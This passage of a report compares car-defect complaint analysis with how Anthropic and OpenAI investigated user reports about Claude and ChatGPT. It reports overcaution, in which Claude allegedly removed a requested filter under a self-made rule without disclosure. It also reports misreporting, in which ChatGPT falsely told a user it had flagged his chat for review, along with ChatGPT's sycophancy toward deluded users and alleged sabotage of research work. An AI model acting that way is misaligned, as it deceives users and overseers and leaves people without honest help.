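A model with an average complaint rate can still have a defect that other cars don't. Suppose that a typical model draws 50 air bag complaints per 100,000 cars. Another model might also draw 50, with 40 for the usual reasons and ten because its ignition switch cuts the power. Even if the ten came on top of the usual 50, a total of 60 would not look unusual, since a count that averages 50 often varies by seven or more through chance. The faulty model would stand out in a count of only those crashes in which the key was in "accessory" and the air bags stayed shut, because the typical model would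 have almost none. Keith Young, the Wisconsin trooper, successfully narrowed his search in much this way and needed only five complaints.

This is consistent with the advice to pool codes. The codes divide complaints by part, which owners often misidentify, while Young grouped them by what had happened to the driver.

The DOT Office of Inspector General found a related problem in how ODI analyzed carmakers' early warning reports. ODI ran four statistical tests on the quarterly totals to find vehicle models that stood out. Outside statisticians told the auditors that using several tests was sound, but that ODI had not consistently calculated a base case, the scores it would expect if no car had a safety defect. Without a base case, staff could not distinguish a real trend from random variation.

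Suppose that ODI tests 5,000 combinations of model and component, and that each has a 1 percent chance of a high score when nothing is wrong. About 50 would score high even if there were no defects. If 55 score high, there may be no defects among them, but if 500 do, there are probably many. Staff need to know the expected number to tell these situations apart. They can't get it from the average for similar cars, because those cars may have defects too, and an average alone doesn't show how much scores vary by chance.

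ODI had also done little to check whether its four tests worked. Analysts normally try a test on data they did not use to build it, but ODI had done this for only one of them, and only when it introduced that test. Staff said one of the tests gave different results on different runs, though the test's developer said the same data in the same order should always produce the same result. Management did not consider the inconsistency a problem. The staff who interpreted the scores told the auditors they had no training in statistics.

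### When an investigation is worth its cost

The number of complaints is not enough to decide whether to investigate, because the decision also depends on how much harm a defect would do. A simple rule is to investigate when the chance of a defect, multiplied by the harm that finding it would prevent, exceeds the cost of investigating.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5 percent chance that a pattern of complaints reflects a real defect, a recall would avoid deaths and injuries valued at $100 million, and an investigation costs $1 million. The expected benefit is $5 million, so the investigation is worthwhile even though 19 out of 20 such investigations would find nothing. The agency would break even at a 1 percent chance of a real defect, or 2 percent if investigators would notice a real defect only half the time. For a milder fault that would cause $10 million in harm, the break-even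 chance would be at least 10 percent.

Nobody knows the chance of a defect in advance, but staff can still use the rule because they need only judge whether the chance is above or below the break-even point. The November 2007 proposal to investigate GM's air bags cited four deaths. With that much at stake, a modest chance of a defect was enough to justify investigating, and an average complaint rate could not have shown that the chance was negligible.

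ODI's officials preferred investigations likely to end in recalls. In 2013 the office declined to investigate headlights that went out, despite about 400 complaints, partly because it doubted the case would lead to a recall. That preference makes some sense for an office with few investigators, since each case takes staff away from another. But the office should rank cases by expected benefit relative to effort, and an unlikely recall for a fault that kills people could easily rank above a likely recall for a minor fault.

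Breaking the work into steps also means that a smaller chance of a defect can justify a call to an owner or a question to the manufacturer, since either takes far fewer resources than a full investigation.

### Finding defects in the text of complaints

Because codes are so unreliable, many researchers have tried to find defects from what owners write. NHTSA's keyword search for unintended acceleration is a useful benchmark because staff checked every match by hand. They found about 59 percent relevant. For the Camry, the search found 958 relevant complaints and missed at least 146, so it caught at most 87 percent.

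Software that learns from examples has sometimes done better, though on easier material. *Identifying leading indicators of product recalls from online reviews* (2017) describes a program that searched Amazon reviews for hazards. More than 85 percent of the reviews it flagged described real hazards, and it found more than 80 percent of the reviews that did. Earlier programs that searched consumer reviews for vehicle defects had classified 62 to 77 percent of the reviews correctly.

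Such results may not carry over to NHTSA's complaints, where serious defects are probably much rarer. Suppose, again for illustration, that 1 percent of 75,000 complaints describe a serious defect, and that a program finds 80 percent of them while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the rest. It would flag about 600 real cases and 3,700 false ones, so only 14 percent of the flagged complaints would describe a serious defect. The program would still help screeners a great deal by cutting their reading from 75,000 complaints to about 4,300, provided that somebody occasionally checks the ones it set aside.

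Some researchers have tried to use complaints to predict recalls. Shi, Qu and Liu (2024) built a model that learns from complaints and recall notices together, then estimates how important each complaint is and which topics will appear in later recalls. Jones and colleagues are skeptical of the high accuracy that some prediction studies report. Those studies often randomly split their data into training and test sets, so a model may learn from complaints filed after the recall it is supposed to predict.

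Repeated text can cause a similar problem. *The record is part of the task* (2026) tested programs on 16,626 recall notices and found that 39 percent of the descriptions of safety consequences exactly matched those in another notice. It kept matching notices together in either the training or the test data so that the programs could not remember the answer. It used NHTSA's own component categories as the correct answers, and those categories involve some subjective judgment. A program can therefore score well by reproducing the agency's habits, including any bad ones.

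Jones and colleagues tested their own method on the GM ignition recalls. The method uses complaint counts to flag models whose complaints about a component stay unusually high for 180 days, and a language model then summarizes what the owners wrote. It flagged 19 of 24 recalled models before their recalls, by an average of 7.43 years. It flagged the Saturn Ion in May 2004, six months before GM opened its first inquiry into the Cobalt's switch, and the Cobalt in June 2006.

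This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers knew which models to look for and counted any electrical alarm whose summary mentioned the ignition, including some that described broader electrical trouble. Across all vehicles, the method raised 15,490 alarms from NHTSA complaints about 1,882 models, or more than eight per model. The alarms lasted an average of 798 days, so more than 1,100 would have been active on a typical day between 1996 and 2025. By comparison, NHTSA opened 37 investigations in 2019. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how many alarms were false. They also did not check how often models without the defect would have passed the same test, so their result, like ODI's, lacks a base case.

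Large language models can handle some text that keyword methods miss or misread. *Benchmarking Frontier Large Language Models Against Official Crash Database Coding* (2026) lists misspellings, ambiguous phrasing and negation among the weaknesses of keyword methods, but says that language models may invent details. The newest and largest model is not always the best choice. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026) describes research on Kentucky police reports in which a smaller model trained for the task was better than general language models at finding crashes caused by an earlier crash, and cost a fraction as much to run. Police reports are more uniform than owners' complaints, so models will probably be less accurate on complaints.

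Programs that sort reports about AI systems have had very uneven results. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) used a program to sort incidents into the risk categories of OWASP, a software security nonprofit. In two categories, 93 percent of the incidents the program put there belonged, but in another only 13 percent did. People measured this by checking 323 of the program's decisions by hand, all about security incidents. Nobody had checked its precision on reports of harm to people, so the analysis started by assuming it was 50 percent.

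## User reports of worse answers from Claude

In August and September 2025, and again in March and April 2026, users of the AI model Claude reported that its answers had become worse. They complained of broken code and forgotten instructions, not injuries. The episodes are relevant here because Claude's developer, Anthropic, later explained in detail how its staff had interpreted many ambiguous user reports. Both times the users were right that something was wrong, and Anthropic took weeks to find all the causes.

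### Three faults at once in 2025

The first complaints came in early August 2025. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, staff found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. They opened an investigation only in late August, after the reports persisted and became more frequent.

There was some reason to doubt these reports. Claude picks each word partly at random, so a user can get a run of poor answers even when the system is working properly. Willison remarked in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that such complaints often turn out to be unfounded. This time there were three faults, all in the systems that run Claude rather than in the model itself.

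The first was a routing error. On August 5, some ordinary requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going by mistake to servers Anthropic had set up for a coming version that could take in much longer texts. At first this affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers misrouted many more, and the share peaked at 16 percent during one hour on August 31. About 30 percent of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

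The second fault began on August 25, when Anthropic misconfigured some servers that use Google's AI chips. Claude then occasionally gave a high probability to words that made no sense in context. An answer to an English question might contain a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious syntax error.

The third fault had a longer history. Claude chooses its next word by calculating a probability for each candidate, and this work is spread over many chips. Some steps used more precise numbers than others, so the word ranked most likely could differ between steps, and the best candidate was sometimes dropped. Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024. In late August 2025 its engineers fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, without knowing that it had also been hiding a bug in a shortcut for finding the most likely words. The shortcut sometimes gave completely wrong results, but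 only in certain configurations, and its behavior could change when engineers turned on debugging tools.

| Fault | Start | Models affected | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | August 5 | Sonnet 4 | September 4; rollout to Anthropic's own platforms and Google's cloud complete by September 16 |
| Words and characters that made no sense | August 25 | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until August 28; Sonnet 4 until September 2 | September 2 |
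| The likeliest word dropped out | August 25 or 26 | Haiku 3.5; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | September 4 for Haiku 3.5; September 12 for Opus 3 |

### Why the reports contradicted one another

Each fault produced different symptoms in different models, at different rates and on different dates. The routing error was "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's next messages usually went there too. One programmer could therefore repeatedly get bad answers while a colleague using the same model noticed nothing. Nearly all the people who used Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud service were unaffected, and they could honestly answer a complaint by saying that Claude was working fine. To Anthropic's staff, the problems together looked like "random, inconsistent degradation".

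Reports of GM's single defect were scattered across several codes. Anthropic had almost the reverse problem, because a user who wrote only that Claude seemed less intelligent could have been describing any of the three faults. Adding all such reports together would show that something was wrong but would not help anyone identify which faults were responsible.

Overlapping faults also make it easy to stop investigating too early. In late August Anthropic announced that it had reversed an update that made Opus 4.1 give worse answers for 56.5 hours. The dates match those of the second fault, which kept affecting Sonnet 4 until September 2. *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025) quotes a September 8 notice in which Anthropic said it had found and resolved two issues. Four days after that notice, Anthropic was removing the third fault from Opus 3 because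 staff had noticed user reports that fit it.

Anthropic normally checks a change with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and releases it to a small group first. These checks missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it may barely change a test score. The scores were also noisy. Staff knew complaints online were increasing but had no good way to match them to particular changes. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with a seemingly routine traffic change made that day.

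Privacy rules slowed the search further. Anthropic limits when its engineers can look at users' conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. NHTSA's screeners could read an owner's account and telephone the owner. Anthropic's engineers often knew that users were unhappy but could not see the answers they were unhappy with, which the engineers needed to reproduce the bugs. Although the limits caused part of the delay, they protect people who tell Claude private things, and many users would want to keep that protection.

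### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

The second episode mostly involved Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, 2026, traced the complaints to three product changes and found that the underlying models and the service that runs them were unaffected.

Users of Claude Code can set how much effort Claude puts into reasoning. More effort generally gives better answers, but it takes longer and uses up more of the customer's allowance. On March 4 Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium, because at high effort Claude sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort was slightly less capable and much faster. Anthropic told users about the change in a dialog box, but most kept the new default, and some began reporting that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic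 reversed the change on April 7.

On March 26, Anthropic introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning. Claude normally keeps this reasoning in the conversation so that it can refer back to why it made each edit. Anthropic wanted to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for more than an hour, which would make the session cheaper and faster to resume. Instead, the program cleared it at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working with less and less record of its reasons, and users saw it repeat itself and make odd choices. Anthropic believes the bug also used up some customers' allowances faster than expected. The company fixed the bug on April 10.

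Anthropic made the last change on April 16, when it released Opus 4.7, a model that tended to write at length. It added a line to Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions sent to the model with each request. The line limited Claude to 25 words between actions and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Anthropic had found no harm in several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, staff ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did. On one evaluation, the word-limit line lowered scores by 3 percent for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed it on April 20. The line probably accounts for few of the complaints, because its effect was small and lasted four days, and most complaints had come earlier.

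### Failing to reproduce the trouble

Anthropic began looking into the reports in early March, but at first neither its evaluations nor its employees' use of Claude Code reproduced the problems. Many employees were using a different version from the public one. An internal experiment made the caching bug harder to reproduce. A separate change to how Claude Code displays its reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the public version. The bug also appeared only in sessions that users had left idle. After they began looking for it, engineers needed more than a week to confirm the cause.

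Anthropic kept investigating, unlike GM's engineers with the stalling Impala. It credited users who had sent feedback from within the program or posted specific examples that staff could reproduce.

The most detailed public report came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. She analyzed 6,852 of her saved session files, containing 234,760 actions by Claude, and found that Claude had begun reading less code before editing it, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*. She called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*).

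Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, answered her in early April and copied his answer to the forum Hacker News, where he posts as bcherny. He pointed out that Claude Code had stopped showing its full reasoning in February, so saved files would contain less reasoning even if Claude was reasoning as much as before. This was a good objection to part of her analysis. He attributed much of the rest of what she reported to settings changes, which users could undo.

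But when another user gave him identifiers for some bad sessions, Cherny read five transcripts and found that Claude had done no reasoning in the turns where it made up facts. The lower default could not explain this, because the user had been on high effort throughout. Cherny suspected adaptive thinking, a feature introduced in February that lets the model decide how much to reason, and suggested turning it off. The user tried this and still got poor results. Others in the thread asked why Laurenzo's report remained closed if Anthropic had just found a possible fault.

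Anthropic's April explanation does not mention adaptive thinking. The caching bug was active when Cherny read the transcripts and may have contributed, but there could also have been a fourth cause. Laurenzo's dates suggest a fourth cause too. InfoQ thought the symptoms she described closely matched Anthropic's three causes, but she placed the start of the decline in late February, before the first of them. Some of that early decline may exist only in her files, for the reason Cherny gave.

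### How users saw the response

Many users were angrier about how Anthropic responded to their complaints than about the faults. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Several users said they felt "gaslit". LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) counted seven weeks before Anthropic fully explained the faults, during which users assumed that the problem was their own. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, was glad of the explanation but called a month's wait "crummy". His team had measured a 47 percent drop in the quality of Claude's code. This was far larger than any figure Anthropic gave, but the two measured different things.

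Anthropic replied that it had listed the changes in its public update log and fully documented the causes. It rejected the popular theory that it was rationing scarce computing power and wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models. That is true of the models in a narrow sense, but Anthropic lowered the default effort on purpose, knowing from its own tests that answers would be slightly worse. It gave speed and customers' allowances as its reasons, and there is no direct evidence of another motive. Still, users who suspected the company of deliberately giving up some quality were right about the first change.

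### The promises of 2025 and the faults of 2026

| What Anthropic promised in 2025 | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|
| More sensitive evaluations | Evaluations missed the caching bug, and only a broader set showed the harm done by the new prompt |
| Continuous evaluations on the systems that serve users | Staff quickly ruled out a fault in those systems, but the trouble was in Claude Code |
| Faster tools for tracing users' reports to a cause | Engineers took more than a week to confirm the caching bug |

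Anthropic may well have kept its second promise. It had prepared for a repeat of the 2025 faults, and the 2026 faults appeared in a different part of its products. It also started investigating sooner, within days of the first change rather than about three weeks after it, as in 2025. Even so, the 2026 episode lasted 47 days from the first change to the last fix, compared with 42 in 2025.

Anthropic wrote in both explanations, in almost the same words, that it had been hard to tell the early reports from normal variation in user feedback. It gave no figure for that variation either time and did not publicly promise to measure it. Similarly, ODI tested carmakers' data without a base case.

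Anthropic's new promises in April 2026 were mostly about catching faults before release. More employees would use the public version, Anthropic would run a broad set of tests on every change to the system prompt, and riskier changes would reach users gradually. These measures address the faults Anthropic had just found, but they would do less for people who run Claude Code automatically, with nobody watching each answer. One Reddit user quoted by InfoQ pointed out that a drop in quality in automated use goes unnoticed until "3 tasks downstream", so these customers may report a fault late or not at all.

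### Accusations of sabotage

In June 2026 Anthropic deliberately made its new model, Claude Fable 5, less effective on requests to develop advanced language models. It disclosed this in the model's documentation, but users would not see when the limits were applied to their requests. AI researchers accused the company of "secret sabotage", according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). Anthropic soon promised to make the limits visible and apologized for "the wrong tradeoff", according to *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). The hidden limits had been in force for two days.

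Later reports were harder to dismiss. On November 24 the developer Pietro Schirano wrote, in a post that drew nearly 3 million views, that Claude models try to sabotage machine learning research "at every stage". Three days later a developer known as Astropulse posted results from two image models he had built, one with Claude and a better one with Google's Gemini Neon in a sixth of the training steps. He added that Gemini had found harmful changes by Claude in his other projects, and that one program ran 1.6 times faster without them, according to MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (2026). His results are decent evidence that Claude did poor work for him, but weak evidence that it did so on purpose, since ordinary mistakes can also slow a program down.

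Edwin Arbus, an Anthropic spokesman, answered on X that Claude "has not been trained to sabotage work". He thought some of the reports described "overcaution", in which Claude sticks too rigidly to rules it has made for itself during a long task. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) reported that he had also acknowledged that Anthropic limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills in training. A developer who finds Claude bad at machine learning could therefore be running into that limit, a self-made rule or an ordinary error, and all three would look much the same. *Claude als Saboteur?* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported that Anthropic had published no formal statement beyond Arbus's posts by November 28.

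One of the November reports concerned more than answer quality. Jake Kozloski, the founder of a dating service, had asked Claude to build filters for race and IQ. By his account, Claude agreed to add the racial preference, later removed it under a rule of its own, and did not tell anyone. Many people would sympathize with Claude's objection to the filter. Overcaution could explain why Claude removed it, but not why it told no one, and an AI developer would need to investigate that failure to disclose even if the answers were otherwise excellent.

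## User reports of delusion and danger involving ChatGPT

Some of the first signs of a more dangerous problem at OpenAI came from users who were delighted with ChatGPT, whereas the people who complained about Claude knew they were getting worse answers. In March 2025, chief executive Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of emails from users who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was helping them grasp mysteries of the universe. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) described the emails in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, after The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

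### Praise as a warning

A car owner who writes to NHTSA has noticed that something is wrong, but a person with a delusion usually hasn't, because false beliefs feel true to the people who hold them. If a chatbot encourages the belief, the user gets what feels like an exciting discovery and an attentive listener, and may well write to thank the company. Staff therefore have to judge such an email by what it claims, even if the writer is happy. A claim that a chatbot has unlocked the secrets of the universe is almost certainly false, and when many people start making similar claims in the same month, the chatbot may have changed.

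Several updates in early 2025 had made ChatGPT more inclined to act as a friend and to praise users' ideas. Altman forwarded the emails to a few senior colleagues and asked them to look into it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said this alerted the company to "new behaviour we hadn't seen before". The emails reached the top of the company at once, which the letters from Cobalt owners never did at GM. But OpenAI had no good way to find out how many other users were having such conversations. Its investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for psychological distress or self-harm.

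OpenAI's head of model behavior, writing as reservoirsamples in *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, reported that more and more people were telling the company that ChatGPT felt like "someone", and that some described it as alive. Most of these people were probably fine. A user can enjoy a chatbot's company without losing touch with reality, so staff would have had to read some of the conversations to identify the users who had lost touch.

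OpenAI also had research that pointed to a problem. Its safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people through a month of daily use. The results, published in March, the same month as the emails, showed that those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. They did not show that heavy use caused harm, since lonely or unhappy people may simply talk to a chatbot more. The researchers suggested that ChatGPT encourage people in very long sessions to take a break. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed, and that the idea lapsed for months. Their objection to the study was fair, but a break reminder is such a small step that even weak evidence could justify one.

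Some users tried to report problems through ChatGPT itself. It had persuaded Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, that he had invented a world-changing mathematical formula. According to Fortune (2025), ChatGPT later told him that it had sent OpenAI "multiple critical flags" and that his conversation was "marked for human review as a high-severity incident". This was false, and ChatGPT had no way to send such a report. Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, found the messages so convincing that he briefly wondered whether it had gained the ability. A user in this position would reasonably think he had alerted the company, even though nobody there had heard from him.

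### The update of April 25, 2025

OpenAI's next update made ChatGPT much more flattering, partly because the company had begun training it on users' approval. In this kind of training, the model answers a prompt, a set of "reward signals" scores the answer, and OpenAI adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful, among other things. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

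A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, so the ratings are useful, but people also like answers that agree with them. OpenAI thinks the new signal from these ratings, together with other changes, weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing with them at the expense of honesty). Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. A careful reader of the March emails might have worried about a user who was thrilled to hear that he was a genius, but if that user pressed thumbs-up, his rating helped train the model to give similar answers.

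OpenAI prepared many versions of the update and gave the best few to small groups of users. Users clearly preferred the answers from a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it every day, four employees told The New York Times. HH also did well on OpenAI's standard tests. But a team called Model Behavior, which talks with each new version to judge its tone, thought HH felt off because it tried too hard to prolong conversations and approved extravagantly of whatever users said.

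OpenAI and its employees describe this warning differently. The company wrote that its expert testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees said that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in HH. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem informally and never recorded it as a test result. In that case, the people who decided on the launch may have received only a vague version of the team's specific warning.

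OpenAI launched HH because the user tests were positive. But those tests measured only whether people liked the new version, and people might like it more because it had improved or merely because it flattered them. The testers' impressions were the only evidence OpenAI had that could distinguish the two. It had no sycophancy test for new releases, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

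The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. Users complained almost immediately. One had mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe" and received a reply that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In its first explanation, quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a longer explanation, it said the launch was "the wrong call" and acknowledged that its testers had noticed something its other measurements did not show. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat bad behavior as a reason to block a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the user tests looked good.

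OpenAI reacted to the complaints about ChatGPT's flattery much faster than Anthropic reacted to those about Claude. The fault was easier to recognize because the flattery was blatant and users could post examples that anyone would understand. But the complaints came from users who had seen through the flattery, while those who believed it were in more danger and had no reason to complain.

The rollback also left part of the problem in place. OpenAI wrote that users now had a version with "more balanced responses". This version, known as GG, dated from late March. Altman had said that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI kept GG to preserve its gains in math, science and coding. Hundreds of millions of people continued to use it after OpenAI had dealt with the public complaints.

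### Counting the people affected

The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The true number is probably higher, since these are only the cases reporters could find, but the count does not show how many of the crises would have happened without ChatGPT. Adam Raine, a California teenager, died by suicide in April 2025 after discussing it with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, and the company then acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

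OpenAI later analyzed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07 percent of users, or about 560,000 of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It found signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15 percent, or 1.2 million. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Having a Mental Health Crisis* reported that more than a million users talked to ChatGPT about suicide each week, and put the total with signs of a serious mental health emergency at about three million. That total appears to be the sum of the separate categories, so it would count some people twice.

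Sampling is a much better method than counting complaints because it does not depend on users recognizing that they are in trouble. But when a condition is this rare, even a small error rate could account for most of the cases. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, for example, that would produce 400,000 of the 560,000 cases. The figures also lack a baseline. Some people develop psychosis or mania before using a chatbot, and some of them later talk to one. To estimate how much ChatGPT adds, OpenAI would need to compare its users with similar people who don't use it, or compare users of different versions.

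OpenAI has since extended this kind of search. Its alignment blog describes AI judges that look for bad behavior by its models across millions of conversations. The judges found problems that users had described, problems implied by a change in a user's tone, and some that users apparently had not noticed, which no complaint system could have found.

### *Doe v. OpenAI*

On April 9, 2026, a woman using the name Jane Doe sued OpenAI in San Francisco. She alleges that the company ignored repeated signs, including her own report, that her former boyfriend was dangerous. The details come from Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026), written by her lawyers. No court has tested this account, and she did not have the man's chat logs when she sued. She knows about his dealings with OpenAI mostly from emails on which he secretly copied her.

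The man, a 53-year-old entrepreneur, had come to believe he had found a cure for sleep apnea. In July 2025, when Doe urged him to see a mental health professional, he replied that ChatGPT scored him "a level 10 in sanity". He wrote, "It did what no person did: it listened." The people who emailed Altman in March had written in much the same way. By Doe's account, he also had ChatGPT write dozens of clinical-looking reports about her and sent them to her family, friends and colleagues.

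| Date | What Doe alleges | How OpenAI allegedly responded |
|---|---|---|
| August 28, 2025 | An automated system flags the man's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons", and he appeals | Shuts the account and rejects the appeal the same day, after "carefully reviewing" it |
| August 29 | OpenAI reverses its decision | Restores the account and apologizes for closing it |
| August 31 | The man demands his paid subscription back and sends a link to a report that scores Doe by name | Treats the matter as a login problem, and later restores the subscription |
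| November 13 | Doe reports him as her stalker and asks for a permanent ban | Replies the next day that her report is "extremely serious and troubling", then never contacts her again |
| December 31 | He uses ChatGPT to encode a threatening message and sends it to Doe and her family | Does not intervene |
| January 2026 | Police arrest him, and he faces four felony counts that include communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon | |

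The evidence about the August reversal is weaker than the complaint suggests. Doe's lawyers write that a human safety worker restored the account although it contained conversations titled "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation". But Doe learned of these titles from a screenshot the man sent her around September 25, almost four weeks after OpenAI restored the account, so the conversations may not have existed when OpenAI reviewed it. The emails she quotes also do not show who made the decision or why.

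The title of the "fetal suffocation" conversation may be less sinister than it sounds. Eugene Volokh, a law professor who read the exhibits, guessed in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026) that the conversation was about the man's theory that sleep apnea in pregnant women suffocates fetuses. The complaint supports this reading, since the files the man listed for OpenAI in August included a paper on that theory and an analysis of a claim about "400 Million In-Utero Asphyxiations Per Night".

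Such material might also explain the original flag. Software scanning for weapons could have misclassified a theory about millions of suffocations as a plan to cause them. A reviewer who checked only for weapons could have been right to call the flag a mistake, yet missed the harassment of a real woman in the same account. NHTSA's staff did something similar with the Toyota Tacoma. They found trapped pedals but took no action because the petition was about electronics. This explanation of what happened at OpenAI is a guess that the chat logs could confirm or rule out.

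Doe's report in November is much stronger evidence, because she wrote it and Edelson PC quotes it at length. She gave the man's name and email address, called him her stalker, and described a report that scored her "31.2 out of 120". She also warned that ChatGPT was reinforcing his delusions and making him more unpredictable. OpenAI needed to verify her claims, since a vindictive former partner might invent such a story to get somebody banned, but it could have done so by checking the man's account. It already had the August flag and, if the complaint is accurate, an email from the man linking to a report about her.

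Doe sent her message to OpenAI's Trust and Safety team, which enforces the company's rules, and to its general support address. Only support replied. If nobody passed her message to a person who could see the flag and the man's earlier emails, then OpenAI had the same problem as NHTSA in 2007, when different people held the Wisconsin trooper's report, the crash study and the owners' complaints.

OpenAI said it was reviewing the lawsuit, had suspended the relevant accounts, and had continued to improve how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026). It said it suspended the man's account on April 8, when it first learned of the situation. That was nearly five months after Doe's report. The statement is hard to reconcile with the reply she quotes, unless "the situation" meant his release,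 which a criminal court ordered that same day. The court had earlier found him incompetent to stand trial, but the state had failed to move him to a mental health facility in time.

On April 13, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account suspended until a May 6 hearing, when the court would consider a longer ban. He also ordered it to give Doe's lawyers the chat logs by April 17, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). OpenAI had argued that cutting off all of the man's access could violate his free speech rights. Volokh shared this concern about a court order, especially because the man had not been heard, but noted that OpenAI was free to close the account on its own.

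Kahn's order did not decide whether the allegations are true or whether OpenAI is liable, and those questions could take a long time to answer. By February, a San Francisco judge had coordinated 13 other lawsuits over mental health harms from ChatGPT, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). By July there were about two dozen suits, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, as Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*.

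In a separate case over a mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The first argument would be harder to make against Doe, who says she told the company what was happening.

### The people who read flagged conversations

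OpenAI described its review process in *Helping people when they need it most* in August 2025, the month it flagged the man's account. When its systems detect a user planning to harm others, they send the conversations to a small team trained on its usage policies. The reviewers can ban the account, and OpenAI may refer an imminent threat to the police. It did not refer cases of self-harm. *Our commitment to community safety* says that OpenAI assumes the best of its users but revokes access when it detects that someone may be planning violence.

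Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" at OpenAI that goes through millions of messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing ones. A worker named Sarah used to feel as though she read people's diaries for a living.

Such a team could quickly fall behind. Suppose software flags one in every 100,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, an illustrative rate. The team would receive 8,000 accounts a week and would need 100 full-time reviewers to spend half an hour on each. Three people could review them at 45 seconds each, the most that NHTSA's lone screener could spend on a complaint, but they would see little more than the passage that triggered the flag. Even half an hour might not be enough for the account in Doe's case, whose owner claimed to have put in "thousands of hours".

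More reviewers would also mean more strangers reading private conversations. People tell ChatGPT things they have told nobody else, and some might stop if they expected staff to read them. This is a real drawback, but it hardly applies to a report like Doe's, in which the person at risk has asked the company to look.

OpenAI has since let ChatGPT use short safety summaries from earlier conversations, so that it does not judge an alarming request in isolation. In OpenAI's tests with GPT-5.5 Instant, this improved safe responses by 52 percent in cases involving harm to others and by 39 percent in cases of suicide and self-harm. The change should help when danger builds over many chats, but a warning from someone outside the conversation still has to reach a person who will act on it.

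### "Vulnerable users" and "misuse" as explanations

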